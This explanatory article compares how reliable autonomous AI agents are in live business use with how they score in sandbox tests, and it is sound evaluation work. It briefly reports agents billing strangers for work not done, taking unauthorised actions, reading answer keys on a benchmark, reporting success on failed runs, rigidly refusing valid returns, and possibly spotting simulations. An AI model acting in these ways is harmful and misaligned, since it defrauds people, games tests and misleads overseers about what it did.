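# Reliability of autonomous AI agents in live business operation compared with sandbox tests

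## Agents, sandboxes and live operation

An AI agent is a program, built around an AI model, that pursues a goal by choosing and carrying out a series of actions through software tools. While a chatbot answers a question and leaves a person to decide what to do with the answer, an agent can look up an order, change a delivery address or send an invoice. *From Chatbot to Digital Colleague* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the shift from chatbots to agents, points out that safety becomes harder to ensure once a system's outputs are actions with side effects. *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) lists Airbnb, Amazon and the digital bank Nubank among the companies that use agents to serve customers.

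Companies usually try an agent out first in a sandbox, a test environment where its actions do not reach the real customers, money or systems they would affect in live operation. Many companies are unsure how far to trust their own tests. *AlphaEval* (2026), a set of agent tests drawn from companies' real work, includes a survey of 27 firms that make AI products. Of these, 63% had low confidence that a new model version improved their product, about a quarter had no explicit criteria for judging it, and 70% left the testing to developers as a side task. The sample is small, but firms whose whole business is AI presumably test more carefully than retailers do.

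### The agent loop

An agent consists of a large language model, which can only take in and produce text, and a scaffold (many engineers say "harness"), which is the software that gives the model its tools, memory, instructions and limits. In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, Bolin (2026) describes how the two work together in OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. The scaffold sends the model a prompt containing the instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request. The model responds with either a final message or a request for a tool call, such as a command to list the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool call, the scaffold carries it out, adds the result to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back. The cycle repeats until the model produces a message with no tool call, and control returns to the user.

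The prompt grows with every pass, and a model can process only a limited amount of text at once. When a Codex conversation grows too long, the scaffold replaces the history with a shorter version, so a detail from early in a long job can be lost before the agent needs it.

Suppose an online shop puts an agent in charge of refunds. The shop is invented, and so are all its figures. The agent handles 2,000 requests a week and takes ten steps over each:

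1. read the customer's request
2. check the customer's identity
3. find the order
4. check the return policy
5. look up the delivery record
6. check whether the shop has already refunded the order
7. decide whether to pay
8. work out the amount
9. issue the payment
10. write to the customer and close the case

A run is one attempt at one request, from start to finish. At ten steps per run, the shop has 2,000 runs and 20,000 steps a week. Ten steps is a realistic length. *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (2026) reports a 2025 survey of 306 practitioners by Pan and colleagues, which found that 68% of agents in production ran for at most ten steps before a person had to step in. Coding agents can run for much longer. Bolin says they could make hundreds of tool calls between one user message and the next.

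A trace is the full record of a run, including its messages, tool calls, results and any stated reasoning. It can end with a report of success even when the run has failed. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of a flight-booking agent that reports a successful booking at the end of the trace, while the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. In the shop, the run has failed if the payment in step 9 never went through, even if the agent sends the friendly message in step 10.

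Anthropic also notes that a test of "an agent" is always a test of model and scaffold together. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), a study of research agents, puts the same point as a formula:

π_overall(a | s) = f( π_LLM(a | s), π_scaffold(a | s) )

Here s is the state, which is the task and everything that has happened in the run so far, and a is the next action. Each π is a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in that state. The agent's policy depends on both the model's policy and the scaffold's, so a shop that keeps its model but rewrites the instructions has a new agent, and the old test results no longer strictly apply.

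The tools themselves, such as the order database and the payment system, are part of the environment. This makes a sandbox possible, because testers can replace the systems that respond to the agent's tool calls without changing the model or the scaffold.

### Four kinds of test environment

The cheapest test environment uses a second language model to play the customer and mocked tools that return invented results. At Nubank, Alcobaça and colleagues used a simulator that plans a range of situations and customer styles and creates a persona for each. The persona's next message depends on the agent's last reply. The simulator also intercepts the agent's tool calls and invents answers that fit the scenario and its earlier answers. If one lookup shows a card in the post, for example, the next will not show it as delivered without a reason. Because the tests involved no real customers or bank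 systems, the team could run more than 16,000 conversations while choosing a new model. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of agent safety, recommends this kind of emulation before an agent gets any real access, because testers can watch an agent try to delete records or transfer money and work out which step led it there.

Sandbox tests leave out the behaviour of real systems, such as slow responses, half-finished payments and records that another department changed overnight. They also leave out real people. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) reviews an experiment in which Seshadri and colleagues compared simulated users with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria on retail tasks. Agents' success rates varied by up to nine percentage points depending on which model played the customer. For the refund agent, nine points is 180 requests a week. The simulated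 customers were also more polite than the real ones and asked more questions. Testing with them overstated agents' success on moderately difficult tasks and understated it on hard ones, so no single correction would fix the scores.

Testing an agent on a copy of the company's systems restores the parts of the business that a simpler sandbox leaves out. A shop, for example, would duplicate its order database, policy pages and payment ledger, cut the connections to the bank and the mail server, and let the agent work on the duplicate. *AI Sandboxes* (2026), a taxonomy of test environments, includes the digital twin, a virtual version that stays linked to a real process or its stream of data. Andon Labs, a company that puts agents in charge of real small businesses, has built "digital clones", which are simulations branched off from a real environment. According to ZenML's *Real-World AI Agent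 Deployment and Long-Horizon Behavioral Evaluation*, Andon Labs built them because an agent in a pure simulation may notice that it is in one, and because nobody can rerun a real business from the same starting point.

Testing an agent on a copy of the company's systems protects the real records and money, and mistakes persist in the copy as they would in the original. If the agent pays a refund twice, the copied ledger shows two payments. But the copy includes only the company's own systems, so testers still have to simulate the bank that rejects a transfer and the customer who loses patience. The copy also starts to go out of date the day the company makes it, unless it stays linked to the original.

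Replay tests an agent on real customers' messages from past cases. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, an OpenAI study, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took ChatGPT conversations stripped of identifying details, cut each one off after a user's message and had a newer model write the next reply. Their analysis covered about 1.3 million conversations. The inputs are as messy as those in live use, and no live user receives the reply. But the method tests only one reply at a time, because the recorded customer's later messages responded to the old model. If the new agent asks for a photo of the damage, for example, the recording won't contain one.

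Replay is harder still when an agent uses tools, because its next step depends on the state of other systems at that moment. Giving an untested agent access to the live systems would risk the harm that the test is meant to foresee. For coding work inside OpenAI, Williams and colleagues used another model to simulate the tools. Without further help, a judging model mistook the simulated continuations for real ones 11.6% of the time. The team then gave the simulating model the original trace, the code as it stood at the time, a store of past tool results and read-only access to network services. The rate rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected if the judge could not tell real from simulated. Replay can therefore work for agents, at least where a company has kept such detailed records.

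A replay of past requests will still miss rare failures. A failure that occurs in one refund request in 50,000 would happen at the shop about twice a year, and a replay of four weeks' requests (8,000 in all) would have roughly a 15% chance of including it.

A test that gives an agent real accounts and a capped amount of money is, strictly speaking, live operation on a small budget rather than a sandbox, because the agent's actions reach real people. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, three models started five businesses each. Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, reports that each business had $1,000, a bank account, a debit card, card payments and no human help. All fifteen lost money, between $18 and $503, well under the cap. Such a test needs no simulated customers or banks, but its scale is limited. The fifteen businesses made twelve sales in total,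 far too few to estimate how often an agent mishandles one.

The cap also limits only the operator's loss. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes an experiment that gave seven agents $300 each. One of them, running on Qwen 3.8, billed strangers more than $12,000, some forty times its budget, for work it had not done. Bottleneck Labs voided the invoices immediately. Andon Labs' rules forbade cold outreach, which protects strangers in a way that a spending cap cannot.

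### Capability and reliability

Capability is whether an agent can do a task at all, and testers usually report it as an average success rate. Reliability is whether the agent succeeds consistently, including under changed conditions, and whether its failures are predictable and limited in harm. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, draw this broader concept from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, where engineers study how a system fails as well as how often. They give the hypothetical example of an airline's agent that receives the same refund request five times under the same policy and approves it three times, so it is capable of approving the refund but does not do so reliably.

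Suppose the shop has two candidates for its refund work, and each gets 1,800 of the week's 2,000 requests right. Agent A fails on every order paid for with a gift card, which is one order in ten, and on nothing else. Agent B can handle every kind of order but has a one-in-ten chance of failing on any of them. Their average scores are equal and B has the wider range, but the shop can send gift-card orders to an employee and let A handle the other 1,800 without a mistake. It can't do the same with B, because it can't predict from the requests which 200 B will get wrong. An agent can also be reliable with very little capability. One that refunds only parcels lost in the post, and hands everything else to a person, may be highly reliable at that one task.

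Two agents with the same accuracy can differ in reliability. The exception, which Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge, is an agent that is right 100% of the time, since it is trivially consistent. In their tests of 15 models released over about two years, reliability rose much more slowly than accuracy.

### Planning errors, rigid decisions and context-blind decisions

An agent makes a planning error when it chooses the wrong steps, takes them in the wrong order or at the wrong time, or loses track of the steps it has already taken. A refund agent, for example, makes one if it issues a payment before checking for an earlier refund. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* describes real cases at an AI-run café in Stockholm, which had excess stock and mistimed orders.

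A rigid decision applies a rule or instruction literally when its purpose clearly calls for something else. In *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions*, DiSorbo, Ju and Aral (2025) gave people and language models a case in which a customer wants to return a shirt that arrived torn, but the shop takes shirts back only in their original condition. Most people (72.7%) would accept the return, while the models mostly refused. Those models date from 2024 and 2025, so the refusal rate may not hold for current ones. *From Literal to Liberal* (2025) calls this fault "rule-rigidity".

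An agent makes a context-blind decision when it ignores facts about the situation that a competent employee would consider. For example, thirty refund requests for the same address come in within an hour. Each is valid on its own, and the agent pays all thirty. Unlike in the torn shirt case, where the rule overrides the decisive fact in the request, the decisive fact here plays no part in the decision.

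### Assisting a person and working unattended

How much harm any of these failures does depends on whether someone checks the agent's output before it takes effect. Suppose the refund agent gets 5% of requests wrong, or 100 a week. If it drafts decisions, and an employee reviews each draft and catches 90% of the errors, 10 wrong decisions a week take effect. If the agent acts without review, its error rate is the same, but all 100 take effect.

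Programmers widely adopted AI coding assistants while the assistants were still far from reliable. Rabanser and colleagues think this happened because a person reads each suggestion first, so a bad one is merely annoying. They think an agent that succeeds nine times in ten but fails unpredictably may be a useful assistant and still be unacceptable as an autonomous system. Practitioners seem to have acted on similar reasoning. *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* reports a finding by Pan and colleagues that practitioners deliberately restrict their agents' autonomy to keep operations stable.

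The harm from mistakes depends on when they are caught as well as how many there are. A reviewer stops a wrong refund before the money leaves the shop's account. The shop discovers an unattended agent's mistake later, often through a complaint, and customers who received too much seldom complain. The same problem applies to AI agents in general, since greater autonomy makes it harder for people to intervene before a failure does harm, according to the International AI Safety Report 2026, as summarized by a law firm in Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks and Safeguards*.

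Review is expensive, and avoiding it is much of the reason for using an agent. At two minutes a request, checking all 2,000 takes about 67 hours a week, the work of nearly two full-time employees. The shop would have to do this with agent B, but with agent A it could check only the gift-card orders, which would take under seven hours.

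## Measuring reliability in a sandbox

Before the shop can cut back on review, it needs to know how often the agent fails, on which requests, and what damage it does. One pass through a list of test cases gives only an average. In a thorough sandbox test, the testers first write down what counts as success on each task. They run every task several times, then again with different wording and with faults in the tools. After each run, they ask the agent how confident it is in its result. They record harm separately from success, because an agent can do damage while completing a task.

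### What counts as success

A benchmark is a standard set of test tasks for comparing models or agents. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark for customer service, with 115 tasks at an online shop and 50 at an airline. In each task a language model plays the customer, and the agent must follow a written policy while it reads from and writes to a database. At the end a program compares the database with the state it ought to be in, and checks that the agent told the customer any facts the task required. The score for a run is

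r = r_action × r_output

where each factor is 0 or 1, so both must be right. The agent can phrase its messages as it likes and look things up in any order. For the refund agent, the equivalent check is that the ledger shows one payment of the right amount to the right customer, or no payment if the policy forbids one.

Yao and colleagues point out that a score of 1 may not be enough. An agent breaks the policy if it processes a return without asking the customer to confirm, but the database still ends up correct. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) describes 201 tasks designed to expose changes that nobody authorised. In one, the user asks for a reply to a customer's email about an outage, and the agent oversteps if it also comments on a linked internal ticket. In another, the user asks to move a meeting to 11am, and the agent sends unsolicited invitations to outside partners. A check for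 only the reply or the new meeting time would pass both runs. The shop should therefore check for payments and messages that shouldn't exist, as well as the expected ones.

Steps that change something deserve the closest attention. In *SABER*, Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025) compared τ-bench traces with successful reference runs. Each extra or missing write cut the odds of success by 55% to 96%, depending on the model and the domain, while each extra or missing lookup cut them by at most 19%. Some of this difference comes from the scoring, since only a write can alter the final database. But the shop is in much the same position, because only the last two of the refund agent's ten steps change anything for the customer.

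### Errors in the answer key

A test can fail a good agent if the expected answer is wrong. To prevent this, Yao and colleagues ran each retail task more than 40 times with an early agent and inspected every task that it seldom or never solved. Even so, the audit by Cuadron and colleagues found many mistakes, and Rabanser and colleagues judged 24 of the 50 airline tasks to be faulty.

In one of the airline tasks, the policy allows a compensation certificate for a delayed flight only after the customer changes or cancels the booking. The customer wanted to do neither, but the answer key included a $150 certificate, so an agent could pass only by breaking the policy. Other answer keys accepted a single outcome where the policy allowed several. Many instructions were also too vague. One simulated customer, for instance, asked to pay with "the credit card" when there were two on file. Cuadron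 and colleagues found such problems in 31 of the 50 airline tasks and 53 of the 115 retail tasks.

They estimate that the faults had capped scores at about 70% for the airline and 92% for the shop. On their corrected airline tasks, GPT-5 rose from 45.3% to 78.9%, and from last place to first among the three models they tested. The team rewrote vague instructions as well as wrong answers, so corrections to the answer keys account for only part of the rise.

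Wrong answer keys also distort measures of reliability. An agent that solves a task and reports high confidence looks overconfident if the key marks it as failing. Rabanser and colleagues compared results on all 50 airline tasks with results on the 26 sound ones. The agents' confidence matched their success much better on the sound tasks, but their consistency did not reliably improve.

τ-bench is not an isolated case. Terminal-Bench sets agents work at a computer's command line, and each task comes with a reference solution. When the team behind *Veritas* (2026) ran those solutions, 22 of 66 failed their own tests, though the team's own set-up may explain some of the failures.

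Other faults inflate scores. *TAU-bench Airline*, a public leaderboard, withdrew one agent's results in December 2025 because the agent's scaffold contained examples from the test. On GAIA, a benchmark of research questions for general assistants, agents had access to a folder of correct answers, and many went straight to websites with copies of them, according to Rabanser and colleagues' dashboard, the *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*. The team has since blocked both routes.

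A business that writes its own tests can catch or prevent most of these faults with little effort by running a known correct solution through the checker, having someone read the traces of any task that every agent fails, and keeping the answers where the agent cannot open them.

### Repeated runs: pass@k and pass^k

Language models pick each next word partly at random, so an agent may handle the same request differently each time. The measure pass@k is the chance that at least one of k runs of a task succeeds, while pass^k (read "pass hat k") is the chance that all of them do. Researchers already used pass@k for code generation, where a program can try several answers and keep one that passes its tests. Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k for work such as customer service, where the company needs the right result every time.

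If an agent succeeds on a task at rate p, and its runs are independent, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

and testers average each measure over all the tasks. Suppose the shop tries two new candidates, agents C and D, on three kinds of request: a parcel lost in the post, a damaged item, and a partial refund on a discounted order.

| | Lost parcel | Damaged item | Partial refund | Average | pass^4 | pass@4 |
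|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent C | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.70 | 0.47 | 0.92 |
| Agent D | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.24 | 0.99 |

For agent C, pass^4 is (1.0^4 + 0.8^4 + 0.3^4) / 3, or (1 + 0.410 + 0.008) / 3, which is about 0.47. For agent D, it is 0.7^4, or about 0.24.

If the three kinds of request are equally common and the agent handles each request once with nobody checking, C and D both get 30% of requests wrong. But the shop can give C's partial refunds to an employee, as it could with agent A's gift-card orders. C then gets 90% of the remaining requests right, while D would still get 70% right if the shop did the same with its partial refunds.

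D is better where the shop can make several attempts and keep a good one, which requires a dependable check and failed attempts that do no harm. Drafting a letter might meet these conditions if an employee picks the best of four drafts. C is better for unattended refunds, because a wrong first attempt pays out the money before another can be made.

In practice nobody knows the true rates, and testers estimate them from n runs of a task, of which c succeed. Yao and colleagues give these formulas, again averaged over tasks:

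pass^k = (c choose k) / (n choose k)

pass@k = 1 − (n − c choose k) / (n choose k)

Here "n choose k" is the number of ways to pick k runs out of n. If an agent succeeds in six of eight runs, there are 70 ways to pick four of the eight, and 15 of them contain only successes. The estimate of pass^4 is therefore 15/70, or 0.21. Raising 6/8 to the fourth power instead gives 0.32, and this method overstates the true value on average.

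Another mistake is to estimate pass^k by raising the average success rate over all tasks to the power k. In the original τ-bench experiments, an agent running on GPT-4o, a model from 2024, succeeded in about 61% of retail runs and had a pass^8 of about 25%. If its chance of success had been 61% on every task, its pass^8 would have been only 2%. The agent must have solved some tasks nearly every time and failed much more often on others, so it was closer to agent C than to agent D.

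### Four dimensions of reliability

Repeating a task under identical conditions tests only one part of reliability. Rabanser and colleagues divide reliability into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety, and score each from 0 to 1. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on the 26 sound airline tasks and on 165 GAIA questions.

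**Consistency** is whether the agent behaves the same way when nothing has changed. The team ran each task five times. Where a model allowed it, they switched off the deliberate randomness in its choice of words, so the remaining variation came from sources such as rounding and server load. The main score is

outcome consistency = average over tasks of (2p̂ − 1)²

where p̂ is the share of a task's runs that succeeded. A task scores 1 if all its runs end the same way and 0 if they split evenly. With the long-run rates from the table above, agent C would score 0.51 and agent D 0.16.

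An agent can get a high outcome consistency score by failing every time. The least accurate agent on the dashboard, with 17% accuracy, scores 0.80, the fifth highest of the fifteen. Scores based on five runs are also too high for erratic agents. An agent that succeeded or failed with equal probability would score 0.2 on average, although its long-run score is 0. Figures from before the final version of the study are wrong because the earlier formula gave zero to every task with mixed results.

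Consistency also covers the agent's actions and its use of resources. The team measured whether the agent used the same mix of actions from run to run, and how many insertions, deletions and substitutions would turn one sequence of actions into another. For resource use, they divided the standard deviation of each resource, such as money or time, by its mean, averaged these ratios, and raised e to the negative of that average. If each resource's standard deviation is half its mean, the score is e^(−0.5), or about 0.61.

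**Robustness** is how much of its accuracy the agent keeps when conditions change:

robustness = min(accuracy under changed conditions / normal accuracy, 1)

An agent that drops from 80% to 72% scores 0.90. The team changed three things in turn. GPT-4o reworded each task five ways, keeping the meaning but adding the typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments of real users. A program renamed data fields and changed the format of dates and times. Another program injected faults such as timeouts and server errors into 20% of calls.

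The fault test was milder than its 20% fault rate suggests. In the published pseudocode, the program that injects faults also retries each failed call up to three times, with a 30% chance of recovery on the first retry, 50% on the second and 70% on the third. All three retries fail about one time in ten, so only about 2% of calls return a fault to the agent. An agent making ten calls would encounter at least one fault in about a fifth of its runs.

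**Predictability** is whether the agent can tell when it has probably failed. After each run the team asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. An agent is well calibrated if it succeeds in about 80% of the runs that it rates at 80. But an agent that succeeds in 70% of its runs and always reports 70 is perfectly calibrated, and its ratings are useless for picking out the failures. The ability to rate successes above failures is called discrimination. The team combines both qualities in a Brier score, turned round so that higher is better:

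predictability = 1 − average of (c − y)²

Here c is the stated confidence, from 0 to 1, and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The agent that always reports 70 scores 0.79. An agent with the same success rate that reports 95 on its successes and 30 on its failures scores 0.97.

Rabanser and colleagues intended their measures to be independent of accuracy, but the predictability score is not fully independent. An agent that always claims complete confidence gets a predictability score equal to its accuracy, so a more accurate model can score higher even if its stated confidence is no better at indicating when it is wrong.

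**Safety**, in the narrow sense used here, is how often the agent breaks a rule and how much harm results. GPT-4o read the traces and looked for violations. On the airline tasks these included changes the customer had not agreed to, wrong amounts, skipped identity checks and exceptions made under emotional pressure. Each violating run received a severity of 0.25, 0.5 or 1, and

safety = 1 − (share of runs with a violation × average severity of those runs)

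If 2% of runs contain a violation, with an average severity of 0.5, the safety score is 0.99. Even with that high score, the shop would have 40 violations a week. Because an average can hide rare disasters, the team reports safety separately. The overall reliability score is the plain average of the other three dimensions.

### How 15 models scored

Reliability rose slowly over 24 months of model releases, with moderate gains on the airline tasks and barely visible gains on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. In late November 2026, the newest models on the dashboard were from April and May, so its scores may not hold for agents built on later models.

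The *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* lists accuracies from 17% to 80% and overall reliability from 0.69 to 0.87. The flat trend within each benchmark is better evidence of slow progress in reliability than this narrower range, because most agents score above 0.9 on two of the three robustness tests and have little room to improve on them.

| Score | Range across 15 agents |
|---|---|
| Outcome consistency | 0.55–0.87 |
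| Robustness to tool faults | 0.81–1.00 |
| Robustness to changed formats | 0.82–1.00 |
| Robustness to rewording | 0.76–0.96 |
| Calibration | 0.36–0.93 |
| Discrimination (0.5 is chance) | 0.54–0.75 |

Most agents coped well with technical faults, but the test was mild. Rewording the requests hurt performance more. The three most accurate agents kept only 85% to 90% of their accuracy when the same request was worded differently. The losses were generally small on the airline tasks and larger on GAIA, perhaps because an airline agent has few actions to choose from and often picks the right one even if it slightly misreads the request. This is mildly encouraging for the refund agent, whose work resembles the airline tasks.

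Calibration has improved noticeably in recent models, but discrimination has not improved on GAIA and has got worse in some of the newest. The team also tested whether agents would be more accurate on the airline tasks if they skipped the ones they gave the lowest confidence ratings. For most models this worked no better than skipping tasks at random, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 showed a modest benefit. The shop therefore can't assume that having an employee check the refunds with low confidence ratings will catch most mistakes. It would have to test this on its own requests first.

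Agents tended to use the same kinds of action from run to run but in a different order. Larger models were often no more consistent than small ones, and sometimes less consistent, possibly because they can find more ways to do a task. Varying the order may be harmless for lookups, but not if the agent sometimes pays a refund before checking whether one was already paid.

The newest models broke far fewer rules than older ones. For all models, the most common violation on the airline tasks was a financial error, such as a wrong charge or refund. A test of the refund agent should therefore include many refunds that are hard to calculate, such as those involving discounts, partial returns and shipping fees.

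Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge several limits to their study. They used only two benchmarks, which cover a small part of what agents do, and ran each model in only one scaffold per benchmark. A language model judged the safety violations and may have misjudged some. The choice of measures is partly subjective. Switching off randomness may have made the agents look more reliable than they would be at the settings that give the best accuracy. For a shop, the most important limit is the small number of customer-service tasks, because 26 tasks can't include many of the unusual requests that real customers send.

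### Stress tests in ReliabilityBench

*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) combined repeated runs, changed wording and tool faults in one experiment. Agents built on two older models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, handled 20 tasks in scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping. Gupta defines reliability as a function R(k, ε, λ), which is pass^k when the wording changes by an amount ε and faults occur at a rate λ. Raising ε or λ alone shows how much each reduces reliability, and raising both shows whether the effects add up.

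The Gemini agents succeeded 96.9% of the time with the original wording and no extra stress. Their success rate fell to 88.1% at the strongest level of rewording, which included irrelevant details and customers who corrected themselves partway through, and to 84.0% under rewording and faults together. The relative loss from rewording, about 9%, is similar to what Rabanser and colleagues found for the most accurate agents, even though the models and tasks were different.

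Gupta's faults did more harm than those in the other study. At a fault rate of 15–20% per tool call, success dropped by 7.5% for a simple agent that alternates between reasoning and acting, and by 10% for a more elaborate one that also reflects on its failures. The simple agent recovered from 38 of the 47 faults it encountered, and the elaborate one from 35 of 52. A likely reason for the difference is that Gupta's program passed each fault to the agent without retrying the call first.

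The experiment is too small to support finer conclusions. Gupta reports that rate limits, where a service temporarily refuses further calls, were the most harmful kind of fault, with a success rate of 93.75%, compared with 96.25% for a mixture of faults. Each figure comes from 80 runs, so the difference is two successes, 75 against 77, which could easily be chance. Gupta also advises companies to expect 70–80% in production from an agent that scores 90% on a benchmark. That margin may be sensible, but the experiment did not measure performance in production.

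### Do capable agents still need reliability tests?

Rabanser and colleagues argue that improvements in models will take care of reliability only when accuracy is close to perfect. They add that researchers keep writing harder benchmarks on which models are again far from perfect. In *New Paper*, an essay on an earlier version of the study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan think an agent doing high-stakes autonomous work needs 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy before the pattern of its failures stops mattering.

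At the shop, an agent with 99% accuracy makes 20 wrong decisions a week. With 99.9% accuracy it makes two a week, and with 99.999% about one a year. The shop could probably tolerate two wrong refunds a week, whatever their pattern, if none was very large. An agent that moves larger sums might need 99.999% accuracy.

The essay expresses doubt that agents built on language models are on course for such accuracy. It predicts that going from 99% to 99.9% will be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%. It also concedes that agents would reach full reliability in three years if the current trend continued in a straight line. Two years of results on two benchmarks can't settle which forecast is right. But the shop has to judge the agent it has now, and the highest accuracy on the dashboard is 80%.

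Another objection is that consistency is not always desirable. A brainstorming tool that produced the same ideas every time would be useless, and an agent that tries different routes may find a better one. Rabanser and colleagues agree, and suggest that each company weight the measures to suit its work or leave some out. For refunds, outcome consistency matters a great deal, because two customers with the same claim should get the same decision. The order in which the agent looks up the policy and the delivery record matters much less, except to an auditor who has to read the traces.

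### How many runs a claim needs

Suppose the refund agent completes 100 test runs without a single failure. Its true failure rate could still be well above zero, because an agent that fails 2% of the time has a 13% chance of getting through 100 runs unscathed. To find the highest failure rate p that is still reasonably compatible with n clean runs, set the chance of such a streak to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

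For small p, the solution is close to p = 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and 3/n is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate.

| Runs without a failure | Upper bound on failure rate | Wrong decisions a week at the shop, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 60 |
| 300 | 1% | 20 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 2 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 0.02 (about one a year) |

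A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so the shop would need about 4,700 runs instead of 3,000 to support the same claim of 99.9% reliability.

The rule assumes that the runs are independent and that the test requests resemble the live ones. Repeating the same few tasks breaks the first assumption. Five runs of each of the 26 airline tasks make 130 runs, which would put the upper bound on the failure rate at 3/130, or about 2%. But an agent that passes all 130 has shown only that it can handle 26 situations. If those were a random sample of everything customers ask for, the agent could still be unable to handle as many as 11% of situations. A test budget has to cover both repeated runs, which show whether the agent is consistent on a task, and new tasks, which show how much of the work it can do.

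The same arithmetic applies to each kind of harm separately. To claim that the agent pays twice in fewer than one case in 1,000, the shop needs 3,000 varied runs with no double payment, even if some of those runs failed in harmless ways. A simulated customer and a copied ledger make that many runs feasible. A claim of 99.999% would need 300,000 runs, which equals almost three years of the shop's requests.

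## Estimating how errors add up over many steps

A sandbox test measures success on runs of the length the testers chose. To estimate an agent's reliability on a longer job, or to decide where a check would help most, the shop has to work out how errors at single steps combine over a whole run. The usual one-line formula can give estimates that are too optimistic or too pessimistic.

### When every error is fatal

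Suppose that each step succeeds with probability p, that errors at different steps are independent, and that a single error ruins the run. A run of n steps then succeeds only if every step does, so

P(success) = p^n

This looks like the formula for pass^k, but it multiplies over the steps of one run instead of over repeated runs. If the refund agent gets each step right 99% of the time, it completes 0.99^10, or about 90%, of its ten-step runs. That leaves the shop with 191 failed requests a week. On a hundred-step job, it would succeed only 37% of the time.

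| Error rate per step | 10 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 1% | 90% | 82% | 37% |
| 0.2% | 98% | 96% | 82% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 98% | 90% |

The failure rate of the whole task is roughly the number of steps times the error rate per step, as long as the failure rate is low. For example, a task with ten steps and a 1% error rate per step fails about 10% of the time.

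### Catching and repairing errors

Many errors, such as most unnecessary lookups, do not ruin a run. An agent may also notice a mistake and put it right. Let e be the error rate per step, and c the share of errors that the agent or a separate check catches and repairs in time. Only the remaining errors count, so

P(success) = (1 − e(1 − c))^n

With e at 1% and c at 80%, the effective error rate is 0.2% per step. Ten-step success rises from 90% to 98%, and failures at the shop fall from 191 a week to 40. If no errors were caught, the shop would need an agent that made a fifth as many errors at every step to get the same result.

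As the catch rate c rises, each additional percentage point removes a larger share of the errors that still get through. Raising c from 80% to 90% halves those errors, as would halving the agent's error rate at all ten steps. Raising it from 90% to 95% halves them again. A shop can also add a check without waiting for a better model. For example, a short program could compare each payment with the order total and the list of earlier refunds before step 9.

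A check in that position can catch errors from any of the first eight steps, but it comes too early to catch a botched payment or a wrong final message. If it catches 80% of the earlier errors and nothing catches the later ones, 96.5% of requests succeed, and 39 of the 71 weekly failures come from the last two steps. If the check also wrongly stops 2% of sound requests, an employee has about 40 extra cases a week.

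The 80% figure for c may not be realistic for silent errors. The two types of agent in Gupta's stress tests recovered from 81% and 67% of tool faults, but such faults usually come with an error message, which an agent that misreads the return policy doesn't get. To measure c for silent errors, the shop could plant wrong amounts in half-finished sandbox runs and count how many the agent or the check corrects before the payment goes out.

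### Half-lives and time horizons

The same reasoning works with time in place of steps. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa and colleagues (2025) at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, timed skilled people on software tasks and then gave the tasks to AI agents. They estimated each agent's time horizon, the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. An agent with a two-hour horizon succeeds on half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours, however long the agent itself works on them.

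Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that each minute of human work carries the same risk of a fatal error. If T is the time horizon, success on a task of length t is then

S(t) = 2^(−t/T)

This is p^n again, with minutes as the steps and p chosen so that p^T is one half. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. Solving for t gives the longest task on which the agent reaches a given success rate:

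t = T × log₂(1/S)

An agent with a half-life of T has an 80% success rate on jobs about 0.32T long and a 99% success rate on jobs about 0.0145T long. The refund agent, with a 1% error rate per step, has a half-life of 69 steps, so it reaches 80% success on jobs of up to 22 steps and 99% on jobs of a single step.

Ord found that this curve, with one adjustable number, fitted METR's 170 tasks about as well as METR's own curve, which has two. The fit suggested that long tasks consist of many parts that must all succeed, and that agents are poor at recovering from earlier mistakes. Ord offered it as a rough regularity in one set of tasks that might not hold elsewhere.

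Horizons have since grown so long that METR can no longer measure them well. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, explains that the test has few very long tasks and that many of the human completion times for those tasks are guesses. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its list and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. In November, METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) wrote in the headline of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that those capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

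### Does the half-life fit?

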